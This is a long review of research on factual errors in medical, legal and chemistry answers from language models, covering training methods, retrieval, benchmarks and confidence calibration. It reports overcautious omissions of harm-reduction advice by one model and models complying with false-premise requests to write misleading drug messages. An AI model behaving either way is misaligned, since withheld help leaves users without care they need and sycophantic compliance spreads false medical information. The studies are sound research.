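GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, scored the model's answers on separate qualities. Scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early in training, while scores for factuality rose until training ended. A model can therefore sound like a medical expert before it has learned the facts. A developer who stopped training when the judge's preferences levelled off would stop too early, and one who used those preferences as a reward would reinforce medical style. Scores on HealthBench's physician-written criteria followed exam accuracy more closely than the judge's preferences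 did.

*MedLLM* (2026) reports an extreme case, in a model with only 0.1 billion parameters. Continued pretraining halved the model's perplexity on medical text, meaning it predicted medical writing much better. But it then answered only 27.9% of four-option exam questions correctly, when guessing would get 25%.

### Rewriting a small collection of texts

A hospital's dosing guidance may fill only a few hundred pages, far too little for ordinary continued pretraining to work well. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) proposed an early solution, which is to have a language model write a much larger and more varied set of texts from the original documents and then train on those texts. They describe how the people, things and ideas in the documents relate to one another.

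Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta developed the idea further in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025). A model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then applies each strategy separately, and the text it writes becomes training data. The researchers tested the method on SimpleQA questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, and on questions about companies' financial reports.

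| Llama 3.1 8B, % correct | SimpleQA subset | Looking up figures in financial reports | All financial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Trained on the original documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| No training, given the right document | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

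The Active Reading scores come from a version in which the model was told what kind of test to prepare for. A version without that hint scored nearly as high on SimpleQA and slightly higher on the financial questions, so the hint explains little of the gain.

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, no form of training made a real difference to SimpleQA scores. Lin and colleagues raised the score of a model of the same size from 7% to 66% by training it on rewritten text. The results aren't directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues deliberately kept the tested facts out of training and Lin and colleagues deliberately included them. That difference is important when a model doesn't know a drug dose, because a small model can learn rare facts if its training text states them in enough ways.

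The method needs a lot of text. Lin and colleagues generated about four billion words from roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles, or about half a million words per article. When they used four or 16 times as many articles, the model's accuracy on questions about the original ones dropped substantially, even though the largest set was still less than 2% of Wikipedia.

The researchers fixed most of this by making each adjustment to the parameters 30 times larger and by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, which protected the model's other abilities. They then generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Li found that model size usually predicts how many obscure facts a model knows, but this result suggests that repetition and varied wording can make up for a large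 difference in size.

The financial questions are probably the best guide to accuracy on drug doses, because both depend on exact figures in reference documents. Active Reading more than tripled the model's accuracy at looking up figures, but over a third of its answers were still wrong. The model without this training did much better when it was given the document. On the full set of financial questions, many of which require calculation or comparison, the relative advantage of providing the document was even larger.

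Medical developers now use similar methods. For *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), researchers turned 178 official guidelines into 17,800 documents. Four models rewrote every guideline as paraphrases and encyclopedia articles, which increased the collection from 5.4 million to about 70 million tokens. The models wrote questions and answers for only half of the guidelines, so researchers can use the other half to test whether a model trained on the collection can answer questions about material it has seen only as ordinary text, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with biographies.

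The developers of QuarkMed, another Chinese medical model, also rewrote drug information. For each generic drug, they merged the package leaflets from different manufacturers, added material from textbooks and encyclopedias, and produced one comprehensive leaflet (*QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, 2025). This could help with doses that appear on a leaflet, but it would help less with the dose for the two-year-old on continuous dialysis, which may appear only in a few journal articles.

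Rewriting can also introduce errors. A model that paraphrases a dosing table, for example, can miscopy a number and repeat it in many documents. Baichuan's developers tried to limit such errors when they generated questions from textbooks and guidelines. A model first answered each question from memory, so that it wrote out its full reasoning, and then corrected the answer against the source. The developers also asked for questions that go from a symptom back to the disease, a direction in which models often fail to recall stored facts.

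### Retrieval

Retrieval adds reference text to the model's input without changing its parameters. A typical system splits its reference works into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and places them in the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with citations. Many systems also use keyword search, or let the model write its own search queries.

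Retrieval can help fill several of the gaps in pretraining text. A hospital can add its own antibiotic policy without publishing it and replace a guideline the day it is revised. A pharmacist can also check the source of a dose, which isn't possible when the model answers from memory.

The benefit is clearest for evidence published after a model's training ended. *MedKIT* (2026) tested five base models on medical evidence from after 2025. On three kinds of question, each with three possible answers, their accuracy averaged 35%, 41% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Given the publication date, the models very likely lack this knowledge, so longer reasoning has almost nothing to recover. On open questions, average scores were 0.47 and 0.67 out of 1 because the language model grading them gave partial marks to plausible but wrong answers.

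When Lin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the right document, its score on the SimpleQA subset rose from 7.4% to 65.9% without any training. This shows how much retrieval could add when the search succeeds. In medicine, Doll and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, retrieval from selected medical sources made clinical answers more factual, and in the other it raised accuracy on medical questions without a larger model. Doll and colleagues recommend retrieval over continued pretraining alone where factual precision matters most.

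In Hambrick and colleagues' small dosing study, the clinical tool OpenEvidence matched the recommended doses more often than the general chatbots did. One would expect retrieval to help in this way, but the products also differ in their underlying models, which could account for some or all of the advantage.

Some studies use "retrieval" to mean finding worked examples rather than looking up facts. Thapa and colleagues used a system that found the two most similar solved problems in a training set and showed them to the model. This raised accuracy on knowledge questions to between 56.1% and 57.3%, about the same as the step-by-step prompt (56.9%). These results measure the value of worked examples and provide little evidence about what a drug reference would add.

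#### How retrieval fails

For a fact the model doesn't already know, retrieval has to succeed three times:

chance of a right answer = s × d × u

Here s is the chance that the system searches, d the chance that the search then finds a passage with the answer, and u the chance that the model uses the passage correctly. If these were 95%, 85% and 90%, the doctor would get the right dose only 73% of the time.

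The search can return the wrong document. A question about cefepime for a child on continuous dialysis may bring up a closely similar passage about adults on ordinary dialysis, whose dose may be quite different. A system may also separate a table from the heading that shows which patients the table covers. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard retrieval often fails on questions that need several steps. To find this child's dose, for example, a system might first need to work out how much of the drug the dialysis removes. Newer systems search again at each step of the reasoning, and some check whether each passage is relevant before the model uses it.

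The model can also answer incorrectly when it has the right document. Llama 3.1 8B got 34% of the SimpleQA questions wrong when given the correct article, although some of these errors may reflect the lack of instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters got 9% wrong. Better models therefore make far fewer of these errors, and a hospital that uses a small model for privacy reasons should test how accurately it answers from supplied documents as well as without them.

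A model is especially likely to misuse a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) studies this using real changes in guidelines. It gives models the clinical topic alone, the topic with the earlier recommendation, or both with evidence from the updated guideline. The comparison shows whether a model gives the old recommendation only when it lacks the new evidence or even after reading it. A doctor would see the same error in both cases, but a better search would help only in the first.

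Retrieved sources can also disagree with each other. Ma and colleagues describe a system in which established medical reference material overrides newly retrieved text unless a highly credible source confirms an update. A classifier estimates the probability that the two conflict. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the system marks its answer as uncertain and refers the decision to a clinician. Favouring established material protects against a poor new study, but could also preserve an outdated dose until the system recognises the revision.

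Finally, in many chatbots the model controls when to search. A model that fails to detect a gap in its knowledge may answer from memory, and a familiar drug name could make this more likely, just as it seems to affect whether models abstain. A clinical tool can avoid the problem by looking up every dose, however confident the model seems, which adds only a little time on easy questions.

### The methods compared

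The results below come from different models and tests, so the sizes of the effects are not directly comparable.

| Method | Information it brings in | Measured effect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning on medical questions | Facts and reasoning in the example answers | Fact score rose from 49.7% to 63.4% in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?* | Unfamiliar facts can make the model less accurate on familiar ones |
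| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | Whether each attempt was right | Fact score rose from 49.7% to 60.2% in the same study | Cannot reward an answer the model never gives |
| Longer reasoning | None | Accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 48.4% to 56.9% with a step-by-step prompt (Thapa and colleagues) | False or missing facts survive further thought |
| Continued pretraining | Large collections of medical text | Mostly ties with the original models (Jeong and colleagues); gains of 1.6 to 6.6 points in German (Doll and colleagues) | The model may learn medical style before the facts, or may already have read the text |
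| Training on rewritten documents | A chosen collection, in many wordings | 66% correct, against 16% for training on the originals (Lin and colleagues, general facts) | Recall drops as the collection grows unless training is adjusted; revised facts need new training |
| Retrieval | A document for the question at hand | Accuracy rose from 7% to 66% when the model had the right document (Lin and colleagues, general facts) | The system finds the wrong document, misuses the right one or does not search |

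## Confident medical errors in current aligned models

Developers now combine several of these methods in one product, and the best products outscore physicians on a demanding test of medical advice. These products still make serious errors, and only some of the errors come from missing facts. Models also leave out advice they could have given, apply a familiar pattern to a case it doesn't fit, and agree with users who are wrong.

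### HealthBench and the physicians' score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own list of criteria from physicians. A criterion carries positive points for something a good answer should include or negative points for a fault. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score, on a scale up to 100, is

score = 100 × points earned / highest possible number of points

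An accurate answer loses points if it leaves out a warning or a follow-up question about a missing detail, so a score of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were correct.

HealthBench Professional followed in 2026 and covers clinicians' use of chatbots for consultations, documentation and medical research. About a third of its cases come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural share. Physicians with unlimited time and web access wrote answers for comparison.

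Long answers have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the adjustment for HealthBench Professional as 1.47 points for every 500 characters above or below 2,000:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

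| HealthBench Professional | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with web access | 43.7 | The Decoder |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | OpenAI |

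Missing knowledge can't be the main reason for the physicians' low score, because they could look up anything they didn't know. They may have written less complete answers than the criteria required, or disagreed with the criteria, as physicians often do. The points that models lose are just as hard to interpret.

OpenAI designed this test and ran it on its own models. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, which is 1.3 points above GPT-6 Astra. The two scores may not be comparable, because the developers may have run the test or adjusted for length differently. Both companies have since released newer models.

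Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, and a doctor could easily miss a wrong dose for an unusual patient without checking it against a reference.

### What the rise since 2024 shows

Scores on the original HealthBench more than doubled in little over a year. OpenAI published these figures with GPT-5 in 2025, including results for HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations:

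| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| o1 (2024) | 41.8 | 7.9 |
| o3 (2025) | 59.8 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning (2025) | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Small GPT-5 with reasoning (2025) | 64.1 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning (2025) | 67.2 | 46.2 |

OpenAI changed the base models, the amount of reasoning and the alignment training over this period, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. But the small version of GPT-5 scored only three points below the full model on HealthBench, although it knows far fewer obscure facts. In Kalai and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, it answered less than half as many questions correctly as the full model. This suggests that HealthBench doesn't depend heavily on rare facts, because the gap in scores there should otherwise have been much wider.

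Other results suggest that stored knowledge is not the main limit on these scores. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points higher in ChatGPT for Clinicians than on its own, but only two points higher than GPT-5. The clinical version can search millions of peer-reviewed sources, though The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the clinical set-up and how much from the design of the test. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant, the free default model, performs about as well as its frontier models on the company's health tests.

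Another subset, HealthBench Consensus, uses only criteria that at least two physicians validated. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 88.7 on it, while GPT-5 scored 95.7 and GPT-6 Astra 95.5. Models have met most of these criteria for some time, and later gains on HealthBench came mostly from criteria outside this subset.

Answer length also complicates comparisons over time. GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted HealthBench score is 56.9, ten points below GPT-5's, but it is very unlikely to have less medical knowledge. Its answers are short, averaging 1,760 characters, and OpenAI may also have changed how it runs the test. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a ceiling set by grading noise, and recommends HealthBench Professional to measure further progress.

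The rise is good evidence that models give more complete and appropriate medical advice than they did in 2024. But it is weak evidence that they are more accurate on rare doses, particularly since Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench's criteria seldom detected a wrong dose.

### Advice left out and advice that is wrong

A model with a high average score can still give a few dangerous answers. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) aimed to count these answers. The 2026 version of their study covers 20 notable models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. They used 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had asked a specialist for advice, and altered details to protect the patients. For each case they listed about 42 things a doctor might do, such as ordering a blood test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians rated every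 action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweighed its harms.

Omitting an action rated 7 or higher counted as harm by omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as harm by commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed. Depending on the system, a doctor who followed the answer exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%. These rates apply to a selected set of difficult cases, and they measure potential harm, not actual injuries to patients.

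Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and the rest were harmful recommendations. Better models made fewer severe errors, but a larger share of those errors were harmful recommendations.

A woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called a cautious second attempt reasonable and described how to give it. After a reaction this severe, the recommended practice is to stop the drug. We can't tell from Gemini's answer alone whether the model lacked that rule or gave too much weight to the patient's wishes.

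Most of the omissions probably do not reflect missing knowledge. The general models scored higher when the prompt asked for a complete answer, even though it did not list the recommendations they had missed. Many omitted actions involved counselling or follow-up, which a model may leave out because the doctor didn't ask about them. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it.

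Every model also did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the recommendations, such as an unrelated item in the patient's history. A model that recommends the right treatment in one version of a case and omits it in another has evidently learned about the treatment. But the clinical tools outperformed the best general models under every prompt, so missing information may explain some of the general models' errors. These tools also come with instructions tailored to medical advice, which could account for part of their lead.

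Wu and colleagues combined both kinds of error in one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when a model recommends inappropriate actions, and recall falls when it omits appropriate ones. Mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 would score 0.72. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. An answer that named the right drug but a different dose or duration received half credit, so the score only roughly measures the dosing errors that missing knowledge is most likely to cause.

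Alignment training may even cause some omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scores, from 0 to 4, the harm caused by what an answer leaves out. On ten "golden hour" (first hour of an emergency) scenarios, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.7 and Claude Opus 0.5. On nine harm-reduction scenarios, which call for advice that makes risky behaviour less dangerous, Claude Opus averaged 0.7 but GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8. In one of these, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts, while four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less. Training probably made GPT-5.2 too cautious on certain subjects, since it is hard to believe that it alone lacked the relevant medical knowledge, but the scores can't prove this.

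### Wrong answers that different models share

Models now make so few errors on exam questions that researchers have little to analyse. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 in February 2026. Each model answered 100 multiple-choice questions in English and in Turkish, with reasoning switched on and search switched off where the apps allowed it. The models got 97.7% of the 1,000 answers right. Half of the questions came from a published book and half were new. Accuracy was only 1.4 percentage points lower on the new questions, so memorised exam answers can't explain much of the result.

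The 23 errors fell on 12 questions. Five questions had more than one error, and on each of them, all the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option. If two models picked at random among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time, and the chance of agreement on all five questions would be about one in 243. The errors were not random. The models may have learned the same false associations from overlapping training data, or some wrong options may have been plausible.

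The shared errors clustered in multi-step probability calculations and in facts that change as research advances. Only the errors about changing facts suggest missing or outdated knowledge, and they make up at most a small part of the 2.3% of answers that were wrong. But board exams test material that textbooks cover well, so this result is weak evidence about knowledge that appears in only a few articles.

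Shared errors make it less useful to check one model's answer with another. However, Wu and colleagues found that final scores were on average 2.6 points higher when a model reviewed a different model's answer than when it reviewed its own. The two findings are compatible if models tend to omit different pieces of advice but have learned many of the same outdated facts. A second model could then flag a missing blood test but still confirm an outdated dose.

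### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar cases

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude missing knowledge as an explanation for models' errors. They wrote 100 questions that a recent medical graduate should be able to answer, and kept only those that at least two of three physicians considered reasonable at that level. Each question suggests a familiar answer but includes a detail that rules it out. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which often appears alongside bleeding in the brain, but this patient has no brain. About half of the questions also include an option to gather more information before acting.

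Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50% each) and o1 (48%). When asked about an unreliable blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist. Three models with specialist medical training scored close to zero, mostly because their reasoning went off topic.

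By design, little of this error comes from missing facts. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to work out that someone without a brain can't have a brain haemorrhage. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what usually comes next, which does harm when the usual continuation is wrong. The same tendency could lead a model to state the common adult dose for a dialysis patient, even though it has learned that dialysis changes the dose.

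The comparison with physicians calls for caution because it included only five of them, and on 20 questions most of the five chose an answer that the researchers considered wrong. The models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning has improved greatly since then, so current models would probably score much higher.

### Confidence when the answer is wrong

In most studies of medical questions, a doctor can learn very little from a model's stated confidence about whether its answer is right. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made up of 655 originals and two rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% among the four options. Their average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when wrong.

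| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

GPT-4o's overall confidence of 63% was below its accuracy, so it was not overconfident on average, but its confidence scores did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores followed a bell curve with the spread that Omar and colleagues report, a right answer would score higher than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bentegeac and colleagues found that the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so part of the problem lies in how models express doubt.

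*Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a test that includes questions in which "none of the above" replaces the right option. Other questions concern an invented organ or lack information needed to answer them. The 12 models tested, from the GPT-4o generation, consistently failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers even when no correct option was available. Errors about the invented organ are purely failures to abstain, since there are no facts about it to know. Missing knowledge may explain some of the other errors, because a model needs to know some medicine to rule out every option.

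Repeating a question is another way to estimate a model's confidence. Kim and colleagues asked each of their questions 15 times, with tiny changes to the patient's age. Even the best models gave the same answer more consistently than their accuracy justified. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on 45% and reliably wrong on 40%, where "reliably wrong" means it gave the right answer in at most four of the 15 attempts. A doctor who asked such a model three times could easily get the same wrong answer each time.

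Models also report high confidence when they explain a document they are given. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, had three models answer 2,000 simulated questions from patients about their scan reports and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. Of the 12,000 answers, 131 contained clinically significant misinformation. Grok 4 rated its confidence at 8 or higher for all of its answers in this group, GPT-4o mini for 93.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 61.5%. These percentages would be more informative alongside the ratings for correct answers, because a model that rates nearly everything 8 or higher will do the same for its errors.

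The models in this study had the patient's report, so they were not missing the findings. They were correct 98.1% of the time when explaining terms but only 82.3% of the time when answering questions about how certain a diagnosis was. Some of those errors could reflect gaps in general medical knowledge, but many were probably errors of interpretation. Adding the patient's age, sex, race and insurance increased the odds of a poor answer by 11% (p = 0.044). Extra information would not have that effect if missing facts were the main problem.

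Most of the models in these confidence studies date from 2024, and the newest, Grok 4, is from July 2025. Later evidence is encouraging. GPT-5-mini declined most of the SimpleQA questions it could not answer, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. But neither result measures whether a model's confidence in a medical answer is now a reliable sign that the answer is correct.

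### Agreeing with a false request

Models sometimes produce false medical information even though they have the knowledge to recognise it as false. In *When helpfulness backfires* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Chen, Gao and colleagues asked five models to write messages based on an impossible claim. One request said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, and the researchers had chosen drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match. The GPT models, including GPT-4o, still wrote the misleading message every time.

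The researchers then told the models that they could refuse, and asked them to recall the relevant facts before answering. GPT models refused up to 94% of the requests. The instructions didn't mention that the two drugs were the same, so that fact must have come from the models. Missing knowledge can therefore explain almost none of the original error.

Alignment training contributes to this problem because raters tend to reward models for doing what a user asks, but it can also correct it. Instruction tuning on a few hundred suitable refusals made two smaller models reject nearly all similar requests, including those about subjects not in the examples. This worked because the models already had the knowledge needed to detect the contradiction. It would not help a model detect a false claim about a drug it had never learned about. The models tested are old, and newer ones may be harder to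 mislead with such simple requests.

### Advice that doesn't reach the final decision

A model can also give good advice that its user doesn't act on. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they chose.

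| | Models alone, given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Fewer than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Fewer than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. The models alone failed to name a relevant condition in about 5% of cases, but their users failed in more than 65%, so missing medical knowledge can explain only a small part of the users' difficulty in identifying conditions. Much of the rest arose in the conversation, where people left out symptoms or did not pick the right suggestion from a model's reply. The models alone chose the wrong action almost 44% of the time, so errors in choosing an action were partly due to the models' own judgement, which may have improved in newer models.

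Doctors also lose some of the benefit. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians each write plans for six of the NOHARM cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. Physicians wrote better plans on average when they had access to AI, but they still scored lower than leading models alone. Some never used the chatbot, and the rest sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

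The transcripts show that GPT-5.4 often made appropriate recommendations that the physicians left out of their plans. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4. A model with more medical knowledge would not have prevented the physicians' omissions, because the missing advice was already on their screens.

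## Errors from missing knowledge in law, chemistry and other fields

Short factual questions measure what a model knows more directly than HealthBench does, and one test asks them across several professions.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put 6,000 questions to 36 models. The questions cover business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and another asks which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models had no access to documents or search tools, and the prompt stated that admitting not knowing is better than giving a wrong answer.

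The test reports two main measures besides accuracy:

score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right, so a model that answers most questions correctly can have a high rate and still make few errors overall.

The table shows four of the 2025 results. The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones.

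| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | about 49% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | about 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about 22% | about −6 |

GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but had a lower overall score than Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that got fewer than half as many questions right. Only three models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

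A model can lead on accuracy partly by guessing, because accuracy counts only right answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 reached a record accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. For every 100 questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models' scores were level. Anthropic saw a similar change in another of its models, Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers.

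Whether such a change is an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. If a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.1 would score 3.6 points below Fable 5. A wrong dose or a misquoted court ruling could easily do the user more harm than a three-point penalty reflects.

The current version of the test has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on this version cannot be compared with scores on the earlier one. In the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions answered correctly and a score of 67, which means it answered about 12% wrongly. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right.

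Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. They score no higher than 64, so they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly. They may know less than Fable 5.2, or they may decline questions they could have answered. LFM3-1.7B has the next lowest rate, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has about 1.7 billion parameters, which is too few to store many specialist facts. A model evidently doesn't need much knowledge to decline most of the questions it would get wrong.

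In Artificial Analysis's 2025 comparison, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best scores in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Artificial Analysis scales each field's scores between the best and worst models in that field, so the comparison can help a law firm choose a model but can't show whether models know less about law than about medicine.

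### Invented and misdescribed court cases

Some of the first well-known hallucinations were in law. A Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT also invented a dissent by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the US Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage, although she had voted with the majority.

In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) measured how common such errors were. They drew random samples of cases from the US federal district courts, the courts of appeals and the Supreme Court. They asked four chatbots questions about these cases, ranging from whether a case existed to what the court had decided and how the decision related to another case. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2 on 88%. The researchers generally had the models give their most probable answer, so random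 variation can't explain much of these errors.

The chatbots did better on newer and better-known cases and on more prominent jurisdictions. This resembles the effect of frequency on trivia and medical abbreviations, since many more people write about a famous Supreme Court decision than about a routine district court ruling. Besides lacking knowledge, the chatbots often accepted a false premise about a case and were poor at judging how likely their own answers were to be right.

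Legal publishers then connected models to their databases of real cases, and LexisNexis advertised its citations as "hallucination-free". Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this claim on three research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still between 17% and 33% of the time.

Retrieval helps legal tools avoid inventing cases, but a tool can still find the wrong case or misdescribe the right one. Dahl and colleagues distinguish legal hallucinations that conflict with a supplied document, for example by misdescribing an opinion, from those that misstate the law. Pretraining on more legal text might reduce misstatements of the law, but a model that misdescribes a supplied document needs to read it more accurately.

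Both studies tested models that are now old. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, created a newer test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, in which AI agents produce legal documents for 120 tasks and three judges score each document against a rubric. The judges also check each document against the task's source documents, and a serious hallucination cancels all credit for the task, even if the work meets every criterion. This addresses the weakness that Farrow and colleagues found in medical rubrics, which often missed planted errors. But because the task supplies the sources, the check is better at catching misreadings than gaps in the model's knowledge of the law.

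### Chemistry and confidence on expert-level questions

Chemistry questions can require both stored facts, such as the properties of a compound, and calculation. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) tested 40 open models on chemistry questions at four levels of difficulty. It scored numerical answers once for an exact match and once with some tolerance. Using both scores helps to separate causes of error, because an answer that is slightly off may come from rounding, while one that is far off suggests a wrong method or a wrong value for a constant.

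Chemistry is also one of the subjects in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. It is unusual among major tests in reporting how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. As *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes, each model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The answers are then grouped by confidence, and the calibration error is

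√( sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × (average confidence − accuracy)² )

A model that is always 90% confident but right only 10% of the time has a calibration error of 80 points. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would have an error of 100 points if it answered everything correctly but always stated 0% confidence.

When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, every model had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. The exam exaggerated the models' overconfidence because its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it. A model that is right on 90% of the questions where it states 90% confidence will look very overconfident if the organisers keep only the questions it failed. This effect is strongest for the models used for screening and weaker for later ones.

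Calibration began to improve soon afterwards. Han (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. The most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard now gets 54.8% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 39.

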